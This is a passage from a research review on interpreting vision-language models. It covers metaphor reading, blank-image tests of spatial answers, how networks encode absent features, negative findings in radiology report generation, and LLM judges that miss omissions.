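Editing the sign would distinguish depiction from support. If it showed 70 instead of 20, "sign" should remain as likely as before, but "residential" should become less likely. Removing the sign would not distinguish them, because both words should become less likely. Adding roadworks and leaving the sign alone would provide another explanation for the low limit, so again only "residential" should become less likely. Hessel and colleagues note that people readily withdraw an abductive conclusion when new evidence appears, and that evidence can be anywhere in the picture.

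Zhang and colleagues encountered the same distinction in training. Their method pulls CLIP's representation of an image towards both the description of the clue and the conclusion. When they also pulled the two sentences towards each other, agreement with people fell. They say this is because "the road is wet" does not mean the same as "it has rained before", so connecting them takes a further step of reasoning. The explanation is sensible, but the drop is weak evidence for it because it was less than one percentage point on the accuracy measure used above.

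Newer models also make errors in that connecting step. In *Seek-and-Solve*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of TAM, introduced DailyClue, a set of 666 questions about everyday scenes, each with an answer and the clue that leads to it. They discarded every question that all three test models answered correctly. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest of the 25 models they then evaluated, at 57%. Six undergraduates averaged only 46%, mainly because they could not identify obscure places, but they beat Gemini on spatial questions by 71% to 61%.

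Adding the correct clue to the prompt raised Claude 3.7's accuracy from 41% to 56%, and the paper concludes that finding clues is the main bottleneck. That may be right for Claude, although a written clue can also supply part of the reasoning. Gemini improved by less than two points and still got 41% of the questions wrong when given the correct clue. Even a map that marked every clue region correctly would not explain those errors.

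### Pictures that stand for something else

Visual metaphors require more inference to get from the clue to the conclusion. *Blending Concepts* (2026) defines the target of a metaphor as what the image is ultimately about, and the source as the concept that gives the target a property. In "french fries are deadly", the fries are the target. One of the two concepts may be absent from the picture, so the viewer has to infer it from context.

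Several datasets record how people read such images. For *MetaCLUE* (2022), Akula, Driscoll and colleagues collected 5,061 advertisements and had annotators write each metaphor in a fixed form, as in "cigarettes are as harmful as bullets". The annotators also boxed the regions that brought each concept to mind and noted whether the concept appeared explicitly, through context, as a logo or as text. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues had annotators explain 3,000 Bangla memes, select the region that carried the visual metaphor and describe its symbolic role.

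Models often get the gist of a metaphor without identifying its parts. *Looking Beyond the Pixels* (Kundu, Shekhar and Bhattacharyya, 2025) used multiple-choice questions about 350 images with clearly intended metaphors. GPT-4o identified the target (the thing being described) 67% of the time, the source (the thing it is compared to) 56% and the property they share 67%. Worked examples and step-by-step prompts raised these scores to 75%, 62% and 74%, while a linguistics expert scored at least 90% on all three. Yet with the same prompts, GPT-4o wrote captions that scored slightly higher than the expert's on automatic similarity to the reference captions. A high caption score is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a metaphor's target from its source.

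*M³R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 images with accompanying text, about half of them metaphorical. A model had to decide whether there was a metaphor, name its target and source if so, and judge the sentiment. GPT-5.5 got the sentiment right in 76% of cases but everything right in only 18%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached 38%. The items were hard by design, because Jiang and colleagues kept only those on which five models, including GPT-5.5, disagreed.

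In 43 of 100 mistakes, GPT-4o followed a slogan or other text and ignored the picture. In another 26, it named an abstract theme instead of the things being compared. For an image that presents a solar farm as a flowing river, one model answer was low-carbon development and environmental protection, which is a fair summary of the message but could have come from the text alone. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) found a related weakness in eight recent models. They consistently favoured literal readings over idiomatic ones, and larger models had the same problem.

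No published study seems to have tested whether an attribution map is faithful to a model's reading of a metaphor. *MetaCLUE*, by Akula and colleagues, comes closest. It gave a CLIP-based method the name of a concept and had it predict a box by comparing the name with the features at each pixel. Average precision was 44% for sources and 33% for targets, even though a box needed only 50% overlap to count. But the researchers supplied the concepts, and the score measures only plausibility. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a related task, in which models judge concreteness and imagery. It reports each token's share of the total attribution and ignores signs, so the result shows neither the direction of an effect nor its overall size.

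Even correct boxes would not show the direction of the comparison, because they are the same for "cigarettes are as harmful as bullets" and "bullets are as harmful as cigarettes", however good the model is. When Akula and colleagues had models choose between each metaphor and a version with the two concepts swapped, the best model was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. These were CLIP and similar models from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

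### Jewellery on a plate

One image in Kundu and colleagues' paper shows a person and a plate of jewellery. The intended reading is "the food is as costly as jewellery", but the image contains no food. The jewellery depicts the metaphor's source, and the plate is the only sign of its target. Cost is the property carried over from jewellery to food.

To reach that interpretation, a viewer has to know that plates normally hold food and that jewellery is expensive, and assume that whoever replaced the meal with jewellery was making a comparison. Jewellery is also shiny, hard and decorative, and nothing in the picture singles out cost. Familiar complaints about food prices probably help the viewer settle on it. GPT-4o or any other model could miss one of these steps, and the paper gives "a woman is as extravagant as a jeweler" as an example of a first guess.

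A heatmap for "food" that highlighted the plate would be correct, even though the plate is empty. In the *GLIMPSE* example, a bright region without noodles indicated an error. The two heatmaps could look equally wrong, and a reader has to know the reasoning behind the outputs to tell which heatmap is correct.

Editing the picture would reveal more. If a model reads the image as people do, its interpretation should change roughly as follows:

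| Change to the picture | Still about food? | Still about high cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the jewellery from the plate to a velvet box | No | Only the cost of jewellery |
| Replace the jewellery with banknotes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the jewellery with pebbles | Yes | No |
| Replace the jewellery with pasta | Yes, literally | No |
| Add a kneeling suitor and an open ring box | No, it is a proposal | No |

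Replacing the jewellery with banknotes keeps the picture's association with expense. A model that relies on expense should therefore give the same reading, while one that has only learned to associate jewellery with "costly" may not.

This experiment would work better if it compared the probabilities of two complete readings that don't name the source, such as "food is expensive" and "food is hard to chew". Jewellery on the plate should make the first more likely, and pebbles the second. A blank image would show which reading the language prior makes more likely. Measuring the probability of "costly" in the original caption would be a worse test, because the model has already written "the food is as" by that point and the plate may no longer make any difference.

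### Would a written argument explain more?

One could object that regions are the wrong unit for explaining outputs like these. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) points out that heatmaps do not show how attributes without a location, such as an object's size or shape, affect an output. The cost of jewellery has no location either. A written argument can include everything the heatmap leaves out: "There is jewellery where food should be. Jewellery is expensive. So the picture means that food is expensive." This argument mentions the absent food, states the rule that jewellery is expensive, and shows that the comparison runs from jewellery to food.

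This is clearly a better description of the reading than two bright patches. It may not describe what the model did, though, because a model can reach an answer in one way and write an argument that gets there in another. Written explanations can also be wrong about the picture. For *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (2024), experts had to edit about 65% of the explanations ChatGPT drafted for a set of visual metaphors.

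In Jiang and colleagues' training experiments, a model trained only on the correct labels got everything right on 36.7% of items, and one also trained to write out its evidence and reasoning did so on 37.5%. The written reasoning did improve metaphor detection and the naming of targets and sources by about four to seven points. But if a model can do almost as well overall without writing an argument, a written argument is little evidence that the answer came from that reasoning.

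*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested this more directly, on models whose reasoning combines text with visual evidence. Altering the visual parts of the reasoning barely changed the answers, while altering the text changed them substantially.

Comparing a model's argument with one written by a person does not show whether the model reached its answer that way. Sakib and colleagues call their measure explanation faithfulness, but it consists of ratings by a language model and similarity to human explanations, so it measures plausibility. Li and colleagues' stricter score for DailyClue also measures plausibility. It counted an answer only if the model's reasoning mentioned an annotated clue, which lowered the scores of three models by two points or less. The small drop is encouraging, but a model may mention the right clue without having used it.

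*Journey Before Destination* (2025) observes that visual faithfulness is well defined only for the perceptual steps of an argument. Anyone can check "there is jewellery on the plate" against the picture, but testing "so food is expensive" requires an intervention, because nothing in the picture shows it directly. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) suggests a starting point. It has a model explain itself first, mentioning only the objects relevant to its decision, and then measures the probability of each possible answer. If the model cites the jewellery, one can replace it with pebbles, delete the original explanation, and ask again. Without the deletion, the model could take "expensive" from its own earlier words.

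## Left, above, behind: a spatial relation tested with a blank image

The jewellery picture gets its meaning from how two things relate to each other. Spatial words such as "left", "above" and "behind" also describe relations, and they are easier to study because questions about them have correct answers. But no patch of a photograph depicts "left". In a picture of a cup beside a plate, the patches show only the cup, the plate and the table.

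### Why two bright objects do not explain "left"

Suppose the cup is to the left of the plate. If someone flips the photograph horizontally, the correct word changes from "left" to "right", but a good heatmap for that word highlights the cup and the plate in both versions. Viewers can tell which side the cup is on from the photograph under the heatmap. The scores show only that both objects mattered, which would be equally true if the word were "near".

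Additive methods credit one part at a time, which is part of the problem. Let x be 1 if the cup is visible and 0 if it is covered, and let y be the same for the plate. One model's score is x × y, which is above 0 only when both objects are visible. Another's is (x + y) / 2, so each visible object adds 0.5. Both models score 1 when both objects are visible and 0 when neither is. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each object 0.5 in both models, which satisfies completeness but does not show how the models differ.

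Covering the objects separately reveals it. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from a difference between four scores:

f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0).

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the average. The result, called the interaction effect, is what two parts contribute together beyond what each contributes alone.

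An interaction can also make important parts disappear from a map. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are on, their effects cancel, and integrated gradients gives the inputs the same attributions as when both are off.

### Scoring pairs of regions

Several methods score pairs of inputs. Integrated Hessians, introduced by Janizek and colleagues, applies integrated gradients to its own output to measure how much one input affected the credit another received. In their example, the pair gets a negative score when both inputs are on, which distinguishes the two cases. For the product above, the method assigns 0.5 to the pair and 0.25 to each object alone, although neither object seems due any credit by itself. Sarpong and Commey describe another pairwise score, the Shapley-Taylor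 index, as a discrete approximation to Integrated Hessians, but here the index differs by assigning the whole effect to the pair.

Most pairwise methods for images and text connect a word to a region. Moeller and colleagues score each combination of a caption word and an image patch, and *MultiSHAP* (2025) does the same for the words of a question. Baniecki (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, reports that such explanations outperform single-part maps on two standard image collections. These methods can show that "plates" in the question goes with the plates in the picture, but they don't connect the cup to the plate.

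*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scores combinations of patches within one image. It masks many different sets of patches and searches for the few combinations that account for the changes in the output. In one example, a multimodal model described a picture as "A dog playing with a basketball". SHAP marked the dog and the ball, while SPEX also found that the two together contributed much more than the sum of their separate contributions. The researchers conclude that the model understands how the dog and the ball interact. That may be right, but they scored the sentence as a whole, so the joint effect may not be on the word "playing".

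SPEX also takes a lot of computation. At its standard settings, a grid of 64 patches would require about 23,000 runs of the model. A pair score still has no direction, so the cup and the plate could have the same positive interaction for "left" in the original photograph and for "right" in its mirror image.

### The blank-image test

A cheaper first step is to find out whether the image affected the relation at all. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, replaced each image with a grey rectangle of the same size and asked the same question again. Their questions came from ViewSpatial-Bench and asked where one thing was relative to another from the camera's perspective. They used the 1,047 questions whose answers lie on a single axis, and offered two opposite answers in random order, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open model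 they studied most closely:

| Relation | Questions | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 518 | 82% | 49% |
| Above/below | 376 | 59% | 60% |
| Front/back | 153 | 31% | 45% |

The left/right answers are grounded, since they are mostly correct with the image and no better than guesses without it. The above/below answers come from a language prior, because removing the image doesn't change the score. The front/back answers are inverted, since the image makes them worse than guessing.

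A single overall figure would have hidden all this. Accuracy across all 1,047 questions falls from 66% to 52%, which looks like a moderate dependence on the image. Some published blind tests report only an overall figure. In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% with images and 53.8% without, a five-point gap that could hide a similar mixture.

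The score on blank images should also be compared with the score a model would get by always giving the same answer, which can be well above uniform guessing. When *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from questions about objects built of blocks, three models answered 3 every time they had to count visible floors, and scored 43%. In a multiple-choice version of another task, the correct option was always the third, and one model scored 100% without images.

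### What to put in place of the image

A grey rectangle, like an image with parts removed, might lower accuracy just because it is unfamiliar to the model, so Liao and colleagues tried five replacements. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two opposite answers so that the more common answer doesn't count for more.

| | Real image | Grey | Black | Noise | Shuffled patches | Mismatched image |
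|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 49.6% | 47.4% | 54.1% | 50.7% |
| Above/below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% | 68.6% |
| Front/back | 31.6% | 46.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 48.9% | 45.7% |

The last column shows the strongest control, which replaces the original image with a real one from another question about the same axis. The input is therefore ordinary but has the wrong content. Left/right accuracy still falls to chance, which rules out the explanation that it falls only because a blank image is unusual. Above/below accuracy hardly changes, so those answers don't depend on what the picture shows or on whether there is one. Liao and colleagues count all five controls as agreeing, although shuffling the patches lowered above/below accuracy by nine points.

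A stricter control keeps the objects and swaps their positions. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) built sets of such image pairs for *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* and asked the same question about both images in a pair. A model that relies on the question alone gives the same answer twice and gets exactly one right. Flipping a photograph easily makes a left/right pair but leaves front and back unchanged. Liao and colleagues consider a clean front/back pair unattainable, which is probably true for existing photographs. Stöhr and colleagues used rendered scenes and 102 pairs of staged photographs in which the objects had changed places.

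In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested another variant, with a grey image and the added option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when answering directly and 43% when told to reason first. Eight reasoning models that other teams had built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it between 6% and 48% of the time. This variant measures something slightly different, because a model could rely on the picture whenever there is one and still guess when there is none.

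### How can a prior know what is above what?

Liao and colleagues describe the above/below prior as a default to "above", but a fixed default can explain only part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results. The model does lean strongly towards "above". With the image present, it was right on about 99% of the questions whose answer was "above" and 40% of those whose answer was "below". But a model that favoured "above" regardless of the question would lose as much accuracy on one answer as it gained on the other, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 70% with a grey rectangle in place of the image.

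The extra information must come from the question, most likely from the names of the objects. In an example from Kancheti and colleagues, a model that had received only a grey image was asked where a cave was relative to some trees. It replied that the cave entrance was "at the bottom of the image" and gave coordinates for it. Caves are usually below trees, so this kind of guess is often right.

A prior-driven model may still answer correctly very often. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, reached a balanced accuracy of 95% on the above/below questions, but Liao and colleagues classify it as prior-driven because removing the image changed little. (Their table of all fourteen models gives only the scores with real images.) If they are right, the object names are nearly enough to answer this part of the benchmark, and even an excellent score is little evidence that a model used the image.

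### Probes and steering

Researchers often look for spatial knowledge inside a model by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activations. They then try steering, which means changing those activations while the model runs to see whether its answers change. The probe predicted the correct answer to above/below questions 94% of the time, compared with 85% for left/right and 77% for front/back. Steering raised the model's accuracy on above/below questions from 59% to 79% and barely changed its left/right answers.

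The same steering raised accuracy by 21 points with the real image and by 19 with a blank grey one. Without the blank-image test, one would conclude that the model detects which object is above the other but doesn't give it in its answer. The method measures how far certain activations already lean towards "above" or "below" and pushes them further in the same direction. If the lean comes from the object names, the push works equally well when the image shows no objects.

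The probe is harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues think it reads the default to "above", but a probe could not use a constant default to identify the questions whose answer is "below". It could be reading the object names, or visual information that the model doesn't use in its answers. Running the probe on grey images would help to decide between these explanations. The study of block objects shows that the second is a real possibility. In that study, a probe recovered the exact number of blocks of each colour for 65% of objects from the image data entering the language model, while the model answered correctly for 3%.

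Steering has the same weakness in other studies. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, extracted a pattern of activations for each position in an image and added it to the activations for the words that name the objects. This reversed the preferred answer in about 64% of cases for the median model, compared with 30% for random noise of the same size. The result shows that these activations can change the answer, but not that the image normally sets them.

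Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. The researchers ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image with the same question, and copied activations from one run into the other. Only the image differed between the runs, so any change in the answer had to come from the image. Copying activations at the image patches changed the answer in early layers, copying them at the object words changed it in a band of middle layers, and copying them at all the text changed it from the middle layers onwards.

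Stöhr and colleagues similarly used their swapped pairs to find the attention heads (the units that move information between positions) that matter most for spatial answers. Disabling at most about 1% of the language model's heads typically removed 90% of the effect. Steering those heads raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 points in three models. These gains are smaller than 21 points but more convincing. Each question has opposite answers for the two images in a pair, so strengthening a guess based on object names could not have raised the score.

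### The image read backwards

The front/back questions gave the strangest result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 48 of the 153 correctly with the images and 69 without them. Reversing every answer it gave with the images would have made 105 correct. The model evidently gets useful information about depth from the images but then outputs the wrong word.

The reversal doesn't extend to depth in general. On staged photographs of objects on a table, the same model got 99.5% of front/behind questions right, and on real scenes it got 73% right when asked which object was closer to the camera. With mismatched images, both scores fell to chance. Liao and colleagues suggest that the model learned a convention for front and back that conflicts with the one in ViewSpatial-Bench.

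If so, "wrong" means that an answer disagrees with that benchmark's answer key, which may itself contain errors. Models that judge depth better would then score worse, and some results fit this pattern. InternVL3 scored 38% with 2 billion parameters, 31% with 8 billion and 28% with 14 billion, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model in the study, scored 22%. When Liao and colleagues rephrased the question as "closer" or "farther", Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored only 33%. But a word-for-word translation of the key would keep any errors in it.

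The broad pattern holds across the fourteen models, with some exceptions. Eleven scored between 66% and 88% on left/right, while the other three were near chance. Nine scored between 22% and 46% on front/back, and the other five were close to 50%. The labels also apply to particular kinds of question, not to a spatial relation in general. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on the image when asked whether something was on or under a table, but on a prior when asked which of two things in a real scene was higher.

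### From a set of questions to one answer

The blank-image test shows whether images mattered over a set of questions, but not whether the image mattered for any single answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about 220 of the 376 above/below questions right with the image and 224 without it, but these need not be the same questions. The image could have corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong. Likewise, some of the correct left/right answers were probably lucky guesses.

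A correct answer on a blank image also doesn't prove that the model guessed when it had the picture. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that when they blocked a model's usual route from the image to the answer, it could use another and still answer correctly. They warn that such experiments can show what a model could do rather than what it normally does. A blank image might likewise make a model guess from the question when it would otherwise have used the picture.

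The test also gives no location, and for relations the location changes between layers. Salazar and colleagues copied the activations of the question's words from a run on one image into a run on another. For spatial relations in natural photographs, the answer followed the copied words 91% of the time, but when the task was to name an object, it followed the image patches 97% of the time. By the time a model writes "left", it mostly draws the relation from the words of the question, which received it from the image in earlier layers. A map of the last word's attention to the image could therefore be almost dark even though the image determined the answer.

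Moving the objects would test a single answer more directly. If a model answers that the cup is left of the plate, moving the cup to the other side of the plate should change the answer to "right", and so should moving the plate past the cup. Moving both together from the left half of the picture to the right half should not change the answer. If it does, the answer probably depended on where the cup was in the picture and not on where the plate was.

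## Answers that rest on something missing from the image

If a model answers that there is no cup in an image, a heatmap has no cup to highlight. An experimenter also has no cup to move, which is how they could test an answer like "the cup is left of the plate." Many useful answers depend on something being absent. Radiologists write "no pleural effusion" when an X-ray shows no fluid around the lungs, and a classifier may label a dog an Irish setter partly because the dog lacks a spaniel's snout.

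### Why the map leaves out the missing thing

Suppose a network's score for "Irish setter" is a − b, where a is 1 if the picture contains a setter's coat and b is 1 if it contains a spaniel's snout. A photograph of a setter scores 1 and a black baseline scores 0, so a complete attribution method must distribute a total of 1. All of it goes to the coat. The snout gets nothing because it is missing from both the photograph and the baseline. Another network might use a alone as its score. Its map for this photograph would be the same, even though the two networks score any picture with a spaniel's snout differently.

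A plain "no" can be even harder to explain. Suppose a model's score for "no effusion" is 1 − b, where b is 1 if the X-ray shows fluid and 0 otherwise. A healthy X-ray and a black image both score 1. If the black image is the baseline and the attributions sum to the difference in scores, they must sum to 0, even though the model checks for fluid, as it should. If they are all 0 except for numerical noise, min-max scaling will stretch that noise over the full range of colours.

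The blank-image test has the same problem. A grey rectangle contains no fluid, so a model that looks for fluid will answer "no", and so will a model that always answers "no". An unchanged answer therefore doesn't distinguish the two models, although it was evidence of a language prior for above/below questions. A mismatched image helps only if it shows an effusion.

### How a network encodes an absence

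Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give this kind of dependence a definition. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation:

f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0]).

Here f is the activation, x is the rest of the input, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The definition is causal, so the snout itself must lower the neuron's activation. Low activation in pictures that contain snouts is not enough, since something else in those pictures could be responsible.

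A network needs only two weights to implement this: a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a positive weight from something else, such as a neuron that detects the setter's coat, to provide activation to suppress. A constant bias can also provide that activation. The simplest case is the formula a − b, where a is the positive input and b is the activation of the concept neuron.

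Hesse and colleagues tested standard explanation methods on a network whose workings they knew because they had set its weights by hand. They modelled the network on the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of fly vision. Some of a fly's neurons respond to rightward motion but are less active when there is also leftward motion. This helps the fly recognise an approaching predator, whose growing image moves in several directions at once.

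The network's first layer compares two video frames to detect left-to-right and right-to-left motion. One output subtracts the right-to-left signal from the left-to-right signal, and the other averages them. The researchers applied integrated gradients and feature visualization, which looks for the input that activates a neuron most strongly. Both methods explained the averaging output correctly. For the subtracting output, both highlighted left-to-right motion but did not show that right-to-left motion would have switched the output off.

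A small network learned to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Its output for "no green pixel" had a negative weight for green and positive weights for red and blue. The standard attribution map highlighted the red and blue pixels, although these were equally common in images with and without a green pixel.

### Two remedies and a warning

One remedy is to compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes. In a photograph of a spaniel, the snout is present and lowers the score for "Irish setter", so it receives a negative attribution. When Hesse and colleagues explained the subtracting output on a video with motion in both directions, the right-to-left motion also received a negative attribution. This works only if the method keeps the sign of the attribution. Class activation maps discard negative values, and many other methods report only its size.

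The other remedy is to reverse feature visualization by searching for the input that minimizes the neuron's activation. For the subtracting output, that input was right-to-left motion.

Both remedies describe what would count against "Irish setter" in general. They do not show which of those things mattered for one particular photograph.

Hesse and colleagues also warn that a negative attribution does not by itself prove an encoded absence, because attributions are noisy. In their test on ordinary photographs, negative attribution averaged 178 on images chosen for containing suppressing patterns, but still averaged 112 on random images. Inserting the missing concept is a more direct check. Adding a green pixel, for example, lowered the average "no green pixel" output from 0.22 to −0.11.

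### Dogs and skin lesions

To find out whether ordinary classifiers encode absences, the researchers tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel in a network's final layer (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions), they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with a patch chosen for its low activation. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with the random patch and to 0.03 with the chosen one. By this test, all 512 channels in VGG19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50 encode an absence.

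These counts are less surprising than they look. The definition requires only that some pattern lowers a neuron's activation, and the researchers had chosen the patches because they lowered it. Almost any neuron with negative weights should meet that definition.

Whether absences affect the network's final answer is a separate matter. Pasting in eight suppressing patches changed ResNet-50's prediction for 84% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch from a photograph of another breed also provides positive evidence for that breed. When the researchers prevented the patches from raising any neuron's activation, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. Absences do influence predictions, then, but most of the 84% came from what the patches added. (The test suppressed only the most important channel for each image, so it may understate the effect.)

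The suppressing patterns often came from closely related classes. One channel that mattered for recognising Border Collies was least active on patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. That makes sense, since ruling out a similar breed helps more than ruling out a car, which is easy to tell from a dog. The evidence is a few illustrated examples, for which the researchers hand-picked three patches out of eight.

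A network can also learn a harmful shortcut from the absence of a feature. In one collection of skin lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by training a network on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch and no malignant one did. Such a network can learn that a patch means "benign" and that no patch means "malignant". The usual correction penalises the network during training if the patch receives attribution for the "benign" score. Hesse and colleagues also penalise the network if the patch receives attribution for the "malignant" score on the same images.

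| Correction | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant lesions only | Malignant lesions with a patch identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| "Benign" score only | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Both scores | 81% | 59% | 43% |

A network trained without any patches also reached 81% on images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their correction removes the bias. But the last column shows that a coloured patch still made the corrected network miss many cancers. It identified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one.

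### Negative findings in radiology reports

Radiologists routinely record what they have ruled out, so systems that draft their reports have to do the same. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid et al., 2024) introduced a model that writes grounded reports on chest X-rays. Each sentence describes at most one observation, and the model adds boxes to mark where it is. The format does not require a box for an absent finding ("No pneumothorax"), a normal region ("Lungs are clear") or an abnormality without a specific location ("Diffuse opacity"). A missing box alone therefore doesn't show whether an abnormality is absent or diffuse.

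*PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention. Its dataset contains 7,037 positive and 3,422 negative sentences from 4,555 X-ray studies. Radiologists drew boxes for 88% of the positive sentences and none of the negative ones. Of the reports with any negative sentence, 84% had just one, typically equivalent to "no (other) significant findings", which doesn't specify what the radiologist looked for or where.

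Newer systems have mostly kept this gap. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) describes CheXTR, which first predicts a set of findings with their locations and then turns the set into a report. The training sets leave out absent findings. One version of CheXTR uses a fixed template that adds a "normal" sentence for each common region without a finding, so the sentence means only that no candidate there passed the system's filters. In one example, the system dropped pulmonary vascular congestion because its score was below the threshold. The report omits this score, which would show readers how close the system came to including the finding.

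Some projects discard negative findings altogether. The instructions for processing reports in *Astra* (2026), a model for CT scans, include deleting every negative finding, and *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) keeps only abnormal findings. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) instead converts "No mass nodule-infiltration was detected in both lungs" into separate records for mass, nodule and infiltration, each marked as absent and assigned to both lungs. These records preserve what was looked for and where, but they only restate the radiologist's sentence and don't show what a model examined.

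A bounding box would not necessarily help explain an answer that a finding is absent. *MIMIC-Ext-CXR-QBA* (Müller, Jungmann and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 42 million questions and answers about chest X-rays, includes boxes for negative findings where possible, but they come from separate software that locates anatomical structures. A box around the left lung shows where the lung is but doesn't show whether anyone looked there.

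A system can also write correct negatives without using the X-ray. Seibold and colleagues scored a constant report that describes every patient as normal. On OpenI, a public set of chest X-rays, it scored 0.615 on GREEN, a measure in which a language model counts clinical errors. MAIRA-2 scored 0.597 and the better version of CheXTR scored 0.586. On a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, the constant report scored 0.160, about half as much as either system. So where most patients are healthy, accurate negatives are weak evidence that a system used the X-ray.

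*RadRef* (2026) compares each statement in a report, including statements that a finding is absent, with what the image appears to support. This comparison can show that "no pneumothorax" is correct, but not how the system reached that conclusion.

### When an absence supports a "no"

Failing to find something justifies a "no" only if the search was complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models apply this rule to text. For example, someone might ask whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title and provide a list of titles that doesn't include the phrase. The answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if it contains the top 20 search results. The answer is also "unknown" if the list is a complete index of the main track only, because the question was about all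 tracks.

The evidence must therefore be complete for the scope it covers, and that scope must include the whole scope of the question. Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of examples, each pair with the same question and facts but different coverage. They tested three fairly small models. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" in 37% of the cases where it should have answered "unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Stating the rule in the prompt lowered these rates to 27%, 13% and 45%, but Haiku then answered "unknown" more often when "no" was justified.

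The models had the most trouble with partial lists, especially when only the type of source suggested that the list was partial. In those cases, no model recognised more than 28% of the partial lists under any of the four main prompts. When the models were asked to write down the scope of the question and of the evidence, the first mistake in 45% to 72% of the incorrect answers was in describing what the evidence covered.

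The same rule applies to X-rays, although an image rarely comes with a statement of its coverage. A search of an image is complete if it covers the right area and would have detected the finding if it were there. Coelho de Castro and colleagues note that they had no side views, which show some findings better, and that the reduced greyscale range of their images can hide a small pneumothorax (air around the lung). An answer of "no pneumothorax" is therefore justified only for a large one.

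The scope of the denial also matters. Under the rules of *RadMatch* (2026), a method for comparing reports, "No consolidation" does not deny a mass or nodule, and "No hydronephrosis" does not deny other kidney lesions, but calling a whole organ "unremarkable" does deny abnormalities in it.

The dataset by Müller and colleagues breaks the completeness rule by design. Its software adds a standard set of negative findings to each case unless the report contradicts them, as if the report listed everything that was wrong. Most of these negatives are probably true, because radiologists tend to mention serious abnormalities. But a model trained on them learns to report findings as absent even when nobody recorded checking for them.

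### Why checkers miss omissions

A second model could be used to check whether a search was complete. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a similar check on notes of medical consultations. Hospitals and clinics use AI scribes to draft such notes, and language models acting as judges compare the drafts with the transcript. The researchers created pairs of notes that differed by one error. In some pairs, the flawed note left out a fact from the transcript, and in others it contained an added or altered statement.

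They tried eight judge designs, which varied in what they checked, how they answered and how often they were asked. When a statement had been added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Given a single note, as in real use, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of perfect ones. To keep costs realistic, none of the judges used extended reasoning.

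Fox and colleagues suggest that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Their results fit this explanation. Rewording the prompt or asking several times barely helped, but listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped more. A multi-step system that did this caught 24.6% of the flawed notes with 2.7% false alarms, and a single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% with 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions, particularly when another part of the note mentioned the missing fact.

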